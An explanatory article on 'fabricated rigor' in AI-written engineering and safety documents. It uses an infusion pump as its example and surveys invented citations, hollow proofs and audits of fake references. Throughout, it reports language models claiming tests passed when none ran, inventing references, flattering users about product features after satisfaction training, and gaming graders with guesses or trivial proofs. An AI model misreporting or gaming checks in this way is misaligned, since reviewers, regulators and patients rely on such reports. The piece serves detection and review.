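# Fabricated rigor in engineering and safety documents written by language models, and how to detect it

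## What specifications, proofs, checksums, audit trails and safety cases are for

Fabricated rigor is the appearance of careful work in a document, such as a citation, a proof or a test result, when nobody did the work or the work does not support the claim. Language models can produce it in any kind of technical writing. It matters most in engineering and safety documents, because people rely on these documents, without repeating the work behind them, when they install software, approve a device or connect a patient to it.

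One example is the infusion pump, which pushes fluid into a patient at a controlled rate. A patient-controlled analgesia pump, which delivers pain relief, also has a button for requesting an extra dose, or bolus, and software controls the pump's response. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these pumps before they go on sale. In its 2014 guidance to manufacturers, the FDA listed software error messages, alarm failures, over-infusion and under-infusion among the problems that users and manufacturers reported most often.

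The paperwork for this kind of pump is also unusually accessible to the public. Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, built software for a generic pump from a model and a list of safety requirements that the agency had released. The University of Minnesota offers a set of development documents for the same generic pump to people who write and review safety arguments. A pump like this needs at least eight kinds of document.

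| Document | Question it answers | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | How could the pump hurt someone? | Whoever writes the requirements |
| Requirement in prose | What must the pump do, or never do? | Programmers, testers, the regulator |
| Formal specification | What exactly does the requirement mean? | Engineers who want a computer to check it |
| Proof | Does the design or code obey the specification in every case? | Engineers who would otherwise have only tests |
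| Test report | What happened when someone ran the software? | The manufacturer's release team, the regulator |
| Checksum | Is this file the one that passed the tests? | The technician who installs an update |
| Audit trail | Who did what, and when? | Nurses, auditors, accident investigators |
| Safety case | Why should anyone believe that the pump is safe enough? | The regulator and, indirectly, the hospital |

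### Hazards and requirements

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazard analysis lists a device's hazards and their causes. The FDA names four system-level hazards for infusion pumps: an error in delivering the right drug, delivery of the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns, electric shock or air in a blood vessel. It then tabulates more specific hazards under eight headings, from electrical faults to user errors. One of the causes it lists is a pump that sits much higher than the point where the needle enters the body, which can let the drug run in by gravity. Another is a corrupted record of past boluses, which makes patients lose track of what they have already had, so they may ask for too much.

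The agency offers these tables only as a framework. Each manufacturer should do its own analysis using established techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It should also review complaints, recall databases and the published literature on similar pumps. This work requires people who know the device well.

Requirements follow from the hazards. A specification is a statement of what a system must do, written in prose or in a formal language. The prose version is usually a numbered list. One entry for the generic pump reads: "No bolus dose shall be possible during the POST." The POST is the power-on self-test, in which the pump checks its processor, memory, displays and alarms before use. The requirement takes a few seconds to write, but it is based on the hazard analysis and somebody's decision that this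 rule is the right protection.

In its 2023 guidance on device software, the FDA asks manufacturers to make such decisions traceable. Each hazard gets an identifier, as do the requirement that controls it, the part of the design that implements the requirement, and the tests that exercise it. A reviewer can then follow the identifiers from a hazard to a test result.

### Formal specifications and proofs

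Prose leaves room for argument about what a requirement means. A formal specification puts it in a language with exact rules, so that a computer can work with it. Kim and colleagues turned the sentence about boluses into this formula:

`A[] (! (POST.POST-In-Progress && ISSM.BolusRequest))`

The inner part is true when the self-test is in progress and (`&&`) a bolus request is active. The exclamation mark means "not", and `A[]` means "at every moment of every possible run". The whole formula therefore means that a bolus request is never active while the self-test is in progress.

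The team translated the English requirements into formulas like this one by hand, which took judgment. This formula describes a request, although the English sentence is about a dose. Another requirement limits the self-test to a set number of seconds. The model contained no self-test operations to time, so the team took the requirement to mean that an alarm must occur if the self-test overran. That reading is sensible, and they explain it openly, but it differs from the listed requirement.

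Given a formula, one can try to prove that the software obeys it. Kim and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches every possible run of a model of the software for one that breaks the formula. Other tools work on the code itself. A verifier, such as Dafny or Lean, mechanically checks whether a proof or program meets a formal statement. The programmer states what must be true when a piece of code finishes and adds intermediate steps where the verifier cannot find the proof alone. The verifier then accepts or rejects the result.

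Formal verification is a stronger check than testing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) explains that a passed test suite shows only that no tested input triggered a bug, whereas a verifier can establish that the code meets its formal specification even on inputs nobody tried. The guarantee covers only what the formal statement specifies, so the verifier's acceptance means little to a reader who has not read that statement.

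Kim and colleagues formalized and verified only 20 of the pump's 97 safety requirements. Another 23 needed details that the model lacked, and 31 were hard to express as formulas, though engineers could still check them on a finished pump. The last 23 concerned the pump's surroundings or were too vague, such as the requirement that unevenness at low flow rates "should be minimal". The proofs covered the model rather than the running program. A tool generated most of the code from the model, but the team wrote the rest by hand to connect the generated code to a clock, the user's buttons and the hardware, and they tested this part rather than proving it correct.

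### Tests, checksums and logs

The pump must issue an alert if someone pauses the infusion for longer than a set time. Kim and colleagues tested this requirement on a prototype that reused the hardware of a real pump. They paused the prototype, waited past the limit and saw it enter the alarm state. A test report records many such tests. For each one, the FDA asks for the expected result, the observed result, an objective verdict of pass or fail, and the version of the software tested. Infusion pumps generally fall under the agency's stricter level of documentation, so the manufacturer has to supply reports on tests of individual units of code and their integration as well as of the complete system. Each "pass" in these reports means that somebody set up a machine, ran the test and compared the observed result with the expected one.

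The version matters because a result holds only for the software tested, and the FDA lists an incorrect software version among the hazards of a pump. A checksum helps identify the version. It is a short value computed from the contents of a file, and anyone with a copy of the file can compute it again and compare. An ordinary checksum catches accidental damage, such as from a faulty download, but IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains that its design offers no protection against deliberate changes.

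A cryptographic hash does offer that protection. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a function with a fixed-length output for which it is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, or to find two different inputs that produce the same output. If the technician's hash matches the one the manufacturer published, and the published value is genuine, the technician has the released file. Computing the hash takes only a moment, but a program has to do it on the actual file. A person can't distinguish a correct hash from a random string of the same length by looking at it.

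An audit trail records events in order, with the time of each and the person or program responsible. It is valuable because it is written as the events happen. The generic pump is required to put a date and time on every log entry. A nurse depends on that log to find out how many boluses a patient received overnight, and so does an investigator after an overdose.

Audit trails also cover development. US rules require medical device manufacturers to keep a design history file, which records how a device's design was developed. The FDA warns that records a developer creates long after the work could raise doubts about its control of the design process. A log entry made at the time of an event is evidence that the event took place, but the same entry written a month later is the writer's account of it.

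### The safety case

None of these documents shows by itself that the pump is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The broader term "assurance case" also covers properties such as security. The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit their information on a new or modified infusion pump as a safety case. A safety case has three elements: a claim that states a property of the system, evidence such as test data or analysis, and an argument that explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

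Part of a safety case for the pump could claim that the pump cannot deliver a bolus before it has finished its self-test. The evidence would be the model checker's result and a set of test reports. The argument would be that the formula captures the requirement, that the generated code behaves as the model does, and that the tests cover the handwritten code. Each of those reasons is also a claim that needs support, so real safety cases grow into trees with many layers. If one of the reasons is false, the evidence may be genuine and still fail to support the claim at the top.

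Most of the effort therefore goes into the argument. The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, since a safety case covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. FDA reviewers compare the arguments with data from devices already on the market.

### How a language model writes such documents

According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a language model first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, with no labels showing which statements are true. Large models rarely get spelling or matching parentheses wrong, because these follow consistent patterns. They make errors on arbitrary facts because those follow no pattern. OpenAI compares such facts to a pet's birthday, which no program could work out from a photograph. Later stages of training should remove these errors but do so only in part.

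Engineering documents contain a lot of both. Test reports share a layout, a numbering scheme and sober phrasing, so a model can reproduce these very well. The number of tests that passed on a particular version of the pump software and the hash of a particular file are much more like the birthday. A model can get these right only if it receives the true values from outside.

Agents make that possible. An agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, for example to read files or run tests. The model still only produces text. It requests a tool in a structured format, and separate software, called the harness, carries out the request (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026). The harness then adds the result to the text from which the model continues. It can also keep a record of the whole run.

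Suppose an agent's report on the pump software contains the sentence "all 214 tests passed". In one run, the model requested the test command, the harness executed it and returned 214 passes, and the model summarized them in that sentence. In another run, the command crashed or the model never requested it, and the model produced the same sentence because reports on finished software tend to include one like it. The wording is identical, but only the first run's sentence reports a test result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for an agent that books flights. The agent may end with the message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. To check the claim about the pump software, a reviewer could look in the harness's record or, better, run the tests again.

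People could always write up tests they never ran, but a long, detailed hazard analysis used to take considerable time, and the visible effort was at least weak evidence that someone had thought about the hazards. Models remove most of that work. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) describes assurance cases as laborious to write by hand and notes that researchers have begun to generate them with language models. Its collections of product assurance cases, taken from two earlier studies, contain 7 written by people and 217 written by a model. Researchers made those cases for experiments, so the ratio doesn't indicate industry practice, but it does show how little effort drafting now takes. Models can also produce formal work in bulk. Vempaty and colleagues had a model attempt 10,550 verified programs for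 a single benchmark.

Ikhwantri and Marijan warn that a generated argument may look structurally valid but lack logical coherence or omit links to the evidence. A reviewer at a regulator or an engineer at a hospital often has only the finished document to judge by, and can't see whether the manufacturer ran the tests.

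## What fabricated rigor is, and how it differs from error and fraud

A reviewer who can't see whether anyone ran the tests has to judge by features of the document, such as the "pass" beside each test or the proof attached to a formula. These features are signs of rigor, which readers take to show that somebody did the work. Fabricated signs are either invented or hollow.

An invented sign refers to something that never existed or never happened, such as a paper nobody wrote or a test nobody ran. A hollow sign is real but does not bear on the claim. Suppose a document claims that the infusion pump cannot deliver a bolus during its self-test, and cites a model checker's result as evidence. If nobody ran the model checker, the result is invented. If somebody ran it on the formula "a bolus request is either active or not active", the result is hollow, because that formula holds for every pump,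 safe or dangerous. Running the model checker would expose the invented result but confirm the hollow one, so to catch the hollow one a reviewer has to read the formula and compare it with the claim.

Whether a sign is hollow therefore depends on what the document claims. Kim and colleagues openly replaced the time limit on the pump's self-test with an alarm for overruns, and a proof of the revised formula supports their claim. If someone copied the result into a table under "self-test duration: verified", it would become hollow, because the proof doesn't show that the self-test finishes within the time limit.

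### Hard cases

Rigor can be fabricated even when the claim it supports is correct. For example, a model might accurately write that a pump placed too high can let the drug flow into the patient by gravity, but attribute this to a journal article that does not exist. A reader who wants to know how high is too high won't be able to look it up in the cited article.

A valid proof of the wrong theorem looks rigorous but doesn't establish the claim it is meant to support. It is harder to spot than a citation to a nonexistent article, because a verifier will always accept the proof.

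Accurate boilerplate is less clear-cut. A pump manufacturer could copy the FDA's hazard tables into its own hazard analysis, and every row would be accurate. But readers take a completed table to mean that somebody considered this pump. If nobody did, the analysis is invented. If an engineer who knows the pump goes through a generated table row by row, striking some hazards and adding others, the engineer has done the analysis, no matter who wrote the first draft. Readers don't take standard text such as a definition of "bolus" as evidence of such work, so copying it isn't fabricated rigor.

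A correct number can still be fabricated rigor if nobody calculated it. Suppose a model writes "calculated battery life: 7.5 hours" without doing a calculation, and 7.5 hours happens to be right. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, quoted in indi.ca's *How ChatGPT Is A Bullshit Artist*, wrote that what is wrong with a counterfeit is "not what it is like, but how it ...". Here, the fault is the invented calculation. An engineer who later changes the battery will look for that calculation, and a reviewer who trusts this number will probably trust the next one, which may be a wrong guess. If the model had written "estimated" and given no method, it would not have fabricated anything.

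Sometimes a document includes a derivation, but the answer came from somewhere else. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) summarizes a study by Ren and colleagues of models that reached correct answers to science problems through invalid shortcuts, such as trying out candidates or picking an answer and then verifying it. The share of such solutions rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on the hardest. The detector missed 39% of the cases that experts had confirmed, so Ren and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds. Checking a guess can be good work, since substituting a number into an equation shows whether the number solves it, but the rigor is fabricated when the model presents the guess as a derivation.

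### Error, hallucination, lying and fraud

An honest error is work that went wrong, as when a tester timing the pump's alarm misreads the stopwatch. One way to distinguish an error from a hollow sign is to ask whether the work would support the claim if every step were correct. A correct stopwatch reading would support the claim about the alarm, so the misreading is an ordinary error. The proof that a request is either active or not is a hollow sign because it would support nothing, however carefully someone carried it out. People also produce hollow signs by honest mistake, for example when an engineer mistranslates a requirement into a formula. Fabricated rigor describes how a document relates to the work behind it and implies nothing about the author's state of mind.

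Hallucination is the usual word for a model's false statements, and OpenAI defines it as a plausible falsehood. An invented citation is both a hallucination and fabricated rigor, but many hallucinations carry no sign of rigor. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions, with no pretense of research. A valid proof of a trivial statement can be fabricated rigor without containing a falsehood, so a tool that looks for false sentences will pass it.

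Lying and fraud depend on what someone knew. A liar asserts what he believes to be false so that others will believe it, and a fraudster knowingly deceives to obtain something, such as a regulator's approval. Suppose a manager submits a model's report that a pump passed 214 tests, but nobody ran them. She committed fraud if she knew this, and was careless at worst if she trusted the model. A court would need to know which it was, but the report is worthless either way to the reviewer who must decide whether the pump can go on sale.

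### Frankfurt's "bullshit"

Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes bullshit as speech produced without caring whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter ignores it. According to the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, bullshit need not be false, because the bullshitter deceives people about what he is up to. The post takes its title from a 2024 article by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, which applies the idea to ChatGPT. The article distinguishes "hard" bullshit, which aims to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. It argues that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because a program designed to produce convincing text has no concern for truth.

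This seems to fit a model that writes "all 214 tests passed" because reports tend to include such a line. It also avoids the question of whether a model can intend anything. *The Polite Liar* (2025) explicitly reads Frankfurt's definition as a description of how text is produced, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". But the label "bullshit" applies very broadly. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge objects to blanket moral judgments and asks for concepts aimed at specific kinds of bad output.

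Fabricated rigor is not the same as bullshit. Flowery sales copy can be bullshit without any sign of rigor, and a careful engineer who proves the wrong formula is not bullshitting, even though the proof is a hollow sign of rigor.

Indifference is also hard to observe from outside. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it by comparing the probability a model assigns to a statement with whether the model asserts it. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two, so it is near 0 for a model that reports its estimates and near 1 for a model whose assertions are unrelated to them. A model that consistently lies also scores near 0, because its assertions are negatively correlated with its estimates.

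They also tested shopping assistants before and after training for user satisfaction. When a small model, Llama-3-8b, had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterward. The model is old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the behavior is very close to reporting a test that nobody ran. Computing the index requires access to the model's probabilities, which a reviewer with a finished PDF doesn't have. A run record or a second run can usually show whether a test took place.

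### Why signs of rigor are weaker evidence now

The case for reviewing documents differently has four steps:

1. Readers infer that a document is sound from its signs of rigor, because these used to be costly to produce without doing the work.
2. Language models produce the signs cheaply, whether or not anyone did the work.
3. So the signs alone are weaker evidence that a document is sound.
4. So a review has to test the link between a sign and the work behind it.

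This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose that, of 100 sound and 100 unsound sets of pump documents, 90 sound sets and 5 unsound sets have full traceability, with identifiers that lead from every hazard to a test result. Of the 95 fully traceable sets, 90 are sound, so when a reviewer finds that a set is fully traceable, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to about 95%. The likelihood ratio, which is the rate of full traceability among sound sets divided by the rate among unsound ones, is 90%/5%, or 18.

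Now suppose that models fill in the identifiers for anyone who asks, and 75 of the unsound sets carry full traceability. The ratio falls to 90/75, or 1.2, and the chance that a traceable set is sound is 90 in 165, about 55%. The sound documents are as good as before, but a reviewer can now learn almost nothing from traceability. Models help honest engineers with their paperwork too, but even if all 100 sound sets were traceable, the chance would be only 57%.

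Checking the work restores much of the reviewer's lost confidence. Suppose the reviewer follows a few identifiers and reruns those tests, and that 95% of the sound traceable sets pass this check but only 10% of the unsound ones do. About 86 sound sets and 8 unsound ones remain, which brings the chance that a remaining set is sound back to about 92%.

Naboulsi offers some quantitative evidence for the second and third steps. The study put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models, some trained only to predict text and others trained further. Asking for citations changed the rate of fabricated ones by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the others. Naboulsi then trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, with no data on whether the sources existed. The program scored the further-trained models' output higher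 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A reader who counts references without opening them would tend to favor the same output.

### Empty paperwork before language models

People wrote empty safety documents long before language models could. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), recounts how the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the aircraft's safety case, with the company QinetiQ in an independent role. The safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

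Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Drawing up the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. He also found problems in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases, and called the result "paper safety". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his list of these problems, which includes excessive length, obscure language and routine outsourcing to consultants who might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about.

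Most of this work was actually done, but it had little value as evidence. People spent years on the Nimrod's safety case, but they had largely settled the conclusion before they began. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted, and they find it in everyday safety work as well as in the history of accidents. An activity can count as evidence of safety only if some result would have led the people doing it to conclude that the system was unsafe.

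The Nimrod safety case shows that an expensive document can still be empty. For British military safety cases of that period, a figure of 5 in 100 unsound sets having impressive paperwork would have been far too low, so models had less trust to undermine. The first step of the argument still holds in a weaker form, which requires only that expensive signs of rigor accompanied real work more often than not. The time and money required also limited how many bad safety cases people could produce. The Nimrod one took four years and £400,000, whereas researchers have had models draft hundreds of safety cases just for experiments.

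Models with tools often do the work they report, and an agent that runs 214 tests and reports 214 passes has fabricated nothing. If most agents behave this way, a reviewer should start out more than 50% confident that the work was done. But that confidence comes from knowing how the agent behaves, and the document adds little to it. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, a reviewer who starts at 90% ends at about 92%.

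Testing every link in a hazard analysis may take nearly as much work as redoing the analysis, but many other signs of rigor are easier to check. Recomputing a hash takes a moment, and running a sample of tests takes less work than writing the whole suite did. A more troubling possibility is that the check itself could become paperwork. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ's involvement was one more sign of rigor, but the safety case still missed the key dangers.

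### Why models produce such text

Researchers at OpenAI first published an influential explanation of hallucination in 2025, and Kalai and colleagues give its current version. They begin by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a mixture of statements, half valid and half plausible errors. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting:

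`err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ`

Here `err_iiv` is the sorting error ("iiv" means "is it valid"), and `|V|/|E|` is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, `δ`, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. The `|V|/|E|` correction is small for a fact like a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for every right one, and the `δ` correction is small for a model that has only learned to predict text.

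A model can't reliably write true statements when it has no way to tell them from false ones, as with a birthday missing from its training text. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% wrong.

A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. But most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, while the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and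 training methods, so they end up favoring models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. They tested this on four leading models of late 2025, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, the safeguard lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary grading but raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 under a stated penalty of one point. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four would have scored higher by never answering at penalties of three and nine points.

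The same could happen in a test report with a box for each result. If the people or programs that grade such reports reward complete forms, a made-up number scores better than an empty box. This is an inference, since the experiments used short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that references fit their theory poorly. Authors publicize their work, so most references should appear many times in the training text, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less well than a database does.

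Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole account. They argue that a language model cannot detect when it lacks a fact and can only continue the text, so no change in grading will remove hallucination. In their view, only an external system that checks claims and forces the model to abstain can do that. The strong version of this argument is hard to reconcile with the fact that models abstain more when told the stakes. Training experiments also provide evidence against it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers significantly without severely degrading performance.

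Rewards for abstaining are hard to set correctly, though. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a model trained from scratch refused 99.9% of the time when given a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing. Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger case for an outside check, because even a model that abstains when it should cannot determine how many tests passed unless something runs them.

No one has shown that grading causes most of the fabrication in practice. Naboulsi found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with further training, which is consistent with grading being the cause. But the study had also predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate should be strongest, and it was not. The models may simply have been following the instruction to cite. Testing whether grading is the cause would require changing the reward during training.

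The theory also explains only invented signs. A valid proof of a trivial statement is not a falsehood, so a bound on false statements does not apply to it. A similar incentive may still be at work, because proving a trivial statement is much easier than proving the right one and gets the same reward if training rewards any proof the verifier accepts.

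## Invented references

A reader assumes that a cited source exists, that the details given will lead to it, and that it supports the claim. Any of these assumptions can be false. An invented reference cites a work that does not exist. A garbled reference cites a real work but gets the authors, the year or other details wrong. A hollow reference correctly cites a real work that does not support the claim.

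Garbled references are mostly ordinary errors, and they were common before language models. Reviews of medical journals have found mistakes in about a quarter of references, according to researchers quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Readers can usually still find the work. But garbled and invented references aren't always distinct, because a model may combine a real paper's subject with made-up authors and a slightly different title. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared programs that check references, and the top-ranked program depended on whether wrong details about a real work counted as invention. Academic conferences have not agreed on whether they should.

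Hollow references, which cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, are the hardest to catch. Searching for the title usually exposes an invented reference, and comparing the details with a database record exposes a garbled one. To catch a hollow reference, someone has to obtain the source, find the relevant passage and know enough about the subject to judge whether it supports the claim. Readers who only check that the link works will miss the problem.

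Programs also struggle to judge whether a source supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a real legal source supported a given passage, and concluded that this is difficult even when the model already has the right source, because a page on the right topic may not support the specific point. SemanticCite, a program that reads a source's full text and rates its support for a claim, reached a weighted accuracy of 84%, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). It can only check sources it can open.

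### Clauses and data sheets

Engineers cite research papers less often than they cite standards and data sheets. A standard is a published set of technical requirements, divided into numbered clauses. A material data sheet lists a product's properties, such as the strength of a plastic. All three failures can occur with these sources, as they could in the documents for an infusion pump:

| Failure | Clause of a standard | Material data sheet |
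|---|---|---|
| Invented | The alarm standard has no clause with that number | The manufacturer never issued the sheet |
| Garbled | The requirement is real, but it is in another clause or edition | The sheet is real, but the grade of plastic is wrong |
| Hollow | The clause covers how loud an alarm must be, but the claim is about how soon it sounds | The sheet gives the strength of new tubing, but the claim is about sterilized tubing |

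In *Bad Specs*, NIA, a trade association for the insulation industry, tried out an AI tool that wrote a specification for insulating chilled-water pipes. The specification cited ASTM C921 for the vapor retarder, the layer that keeps moisture in the air away from the cold pipe. ASTM C921 covers the properties of the outer jacketing, not the performance of vapor retarders on this kind of foam insulation. Because it is a real insulation standard, checking that it exists would not have revealed the error. The specification also set no limit on how much water vapor the layer could let through, so an inspector would have had no value to test it against.

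Nobody appears to have measured how often any of the three failures occurs in references to clauses or data sheets in engineering documents. The closest figures come from law, which also has numbered provisions. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law and checked every section they cited from memory. The best models almost never invented a citation. Gemini 4 Carbon invented 3 of its 3,995 citations, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen invented 4 of its 4,489. All 33 models together invented 19,815 citations. Of these, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and the rest named a section that a real law does not have.

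Older models did far worse with research papers. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o, write 17,443 references without searching. The researchers could confirm no more than 47.5% of any model's references as real works. Some of the others may have been real works missing from the databases, but a sample suggested that many were invented.

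The results on Thai law may not carry over to engineering standards. Statutes are public, but many standards must be bought, so a model may have seen little of their text and a reader may be unable to check a clause. For example, a review of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) found wrong clause numbers for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI systems, in seven rows of a table and in a worked example. The reviewers could not check the book's references to ISO/IEC 27001, which was behind a paywall, and recorded them as unverified. The Thai figures also count only citations of sections that don't exist, so they leave out real sections cited for the wrong point.

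Two studies in engineering fields had experts distinguish invented sources from irrelevant ones. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had architects and fire engineers grade models' answers about Hong Kong's fire code. An answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause scored 80%, while one with fabricated content scored 30%. That ordering makes sense for an exam, but in a building file a reviewer is more likely to miss the irrelevant clause. The models' average accuracy scores, roughly 57 to 65, combine these faults with omissions and misunderstandings.

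*An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. Experts marked each citation as correct and relevant, nonexistent, real but irrelevant, or impossible to open. Some models had "hallucination" rates of up to 40%, but the researchers calculated the rate from the share of correct citations, so it appears to combine invented sources with real but irrelevant ones.

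### How many have reached print

Research papers are easier to study, because large databases list most of them. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published an audit in The Lancet in May 2026. It covered nearly 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP, a program compared each reference that had an identifier with the database record for that identifier. If the two disagreed, the program filtered out likely false alarms and searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classified a reference as fabricated if none of these databases had the work, and as an error if the work existed under another identifier.

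Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) describes an audit that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two, but in a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Those 18 matched the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

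In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Some titles never match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. The researchers treated the earlier level as the normal rate of error and everything above it as invention. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

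The wider coverage explains only part of the gap between the two totals. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice what the Columbia team found in more than three years of papers. The main reason is probably that the Columbia team checked only references with identifiers, about 97 million of 126 million. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the team could count an invented reference only if it came with a false identifier.

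The two numbers also measure different things. The Columbia team classified individual references, and 91% of those its system labeled fabricated were fabricated. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not measure how many the system missed. The team's total is therefore best read as a minimum. The larger figure is a statistical estimate that doesn't identify which references were invented, and it depends on the normal error rate having stayed constant since 2022.

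Neither study proves that language models caused the rise. The Columbia team lists other possible causes, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are more common in papers and fields whose writing shows more signs of AI use, which is some evidence that models are largely responsible.

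Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from six conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged 4,104 references whose titles it couldn't match, and the researchers then searched for those works by hand. They confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. They looked only at references that mentioned certain conferences or arXiv, so the true number is probably higher. Conference organizers have since begun checking too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that final checks at ACL 2026, part of the same series of conferences, found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

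Peer review catches few of these references. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and reported 100 invented references in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 66 of the references as wholly made up and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. At least 29 had a link or identifier that led to a different, real paper, which could satisfy a reviewer who checked only that the link worked.

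Not all 100 are invented in the sense used here. One is a garbled reference to a real paper, with the wrong conference, two authors missing and one added. Another had already appeared in an early version of a different paper, and the NeurIPS authors or their model may have copied it from there.

Reports by governments and consultants also contain invented references. Deloitte refunded A$98,000 for a report in Australia, and Ansari also mentions US government reports that needed corrections. A health workforce plan that Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited nonexistent papers too, and KPMG withdrew a report in a similar case. Nobody seems to have counted invented references across such documents, but Zhao and colleagues expect them to be more common there than in science, which has better databases and more layers of review.

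### How checking tools work

A program that checks references can fail at any step. It first finds the reference list and splits each entry into fields such as title, authors and year. It then looks up each entry in databases, compares the fields with the record it finds, and decides whether to flag the reference.

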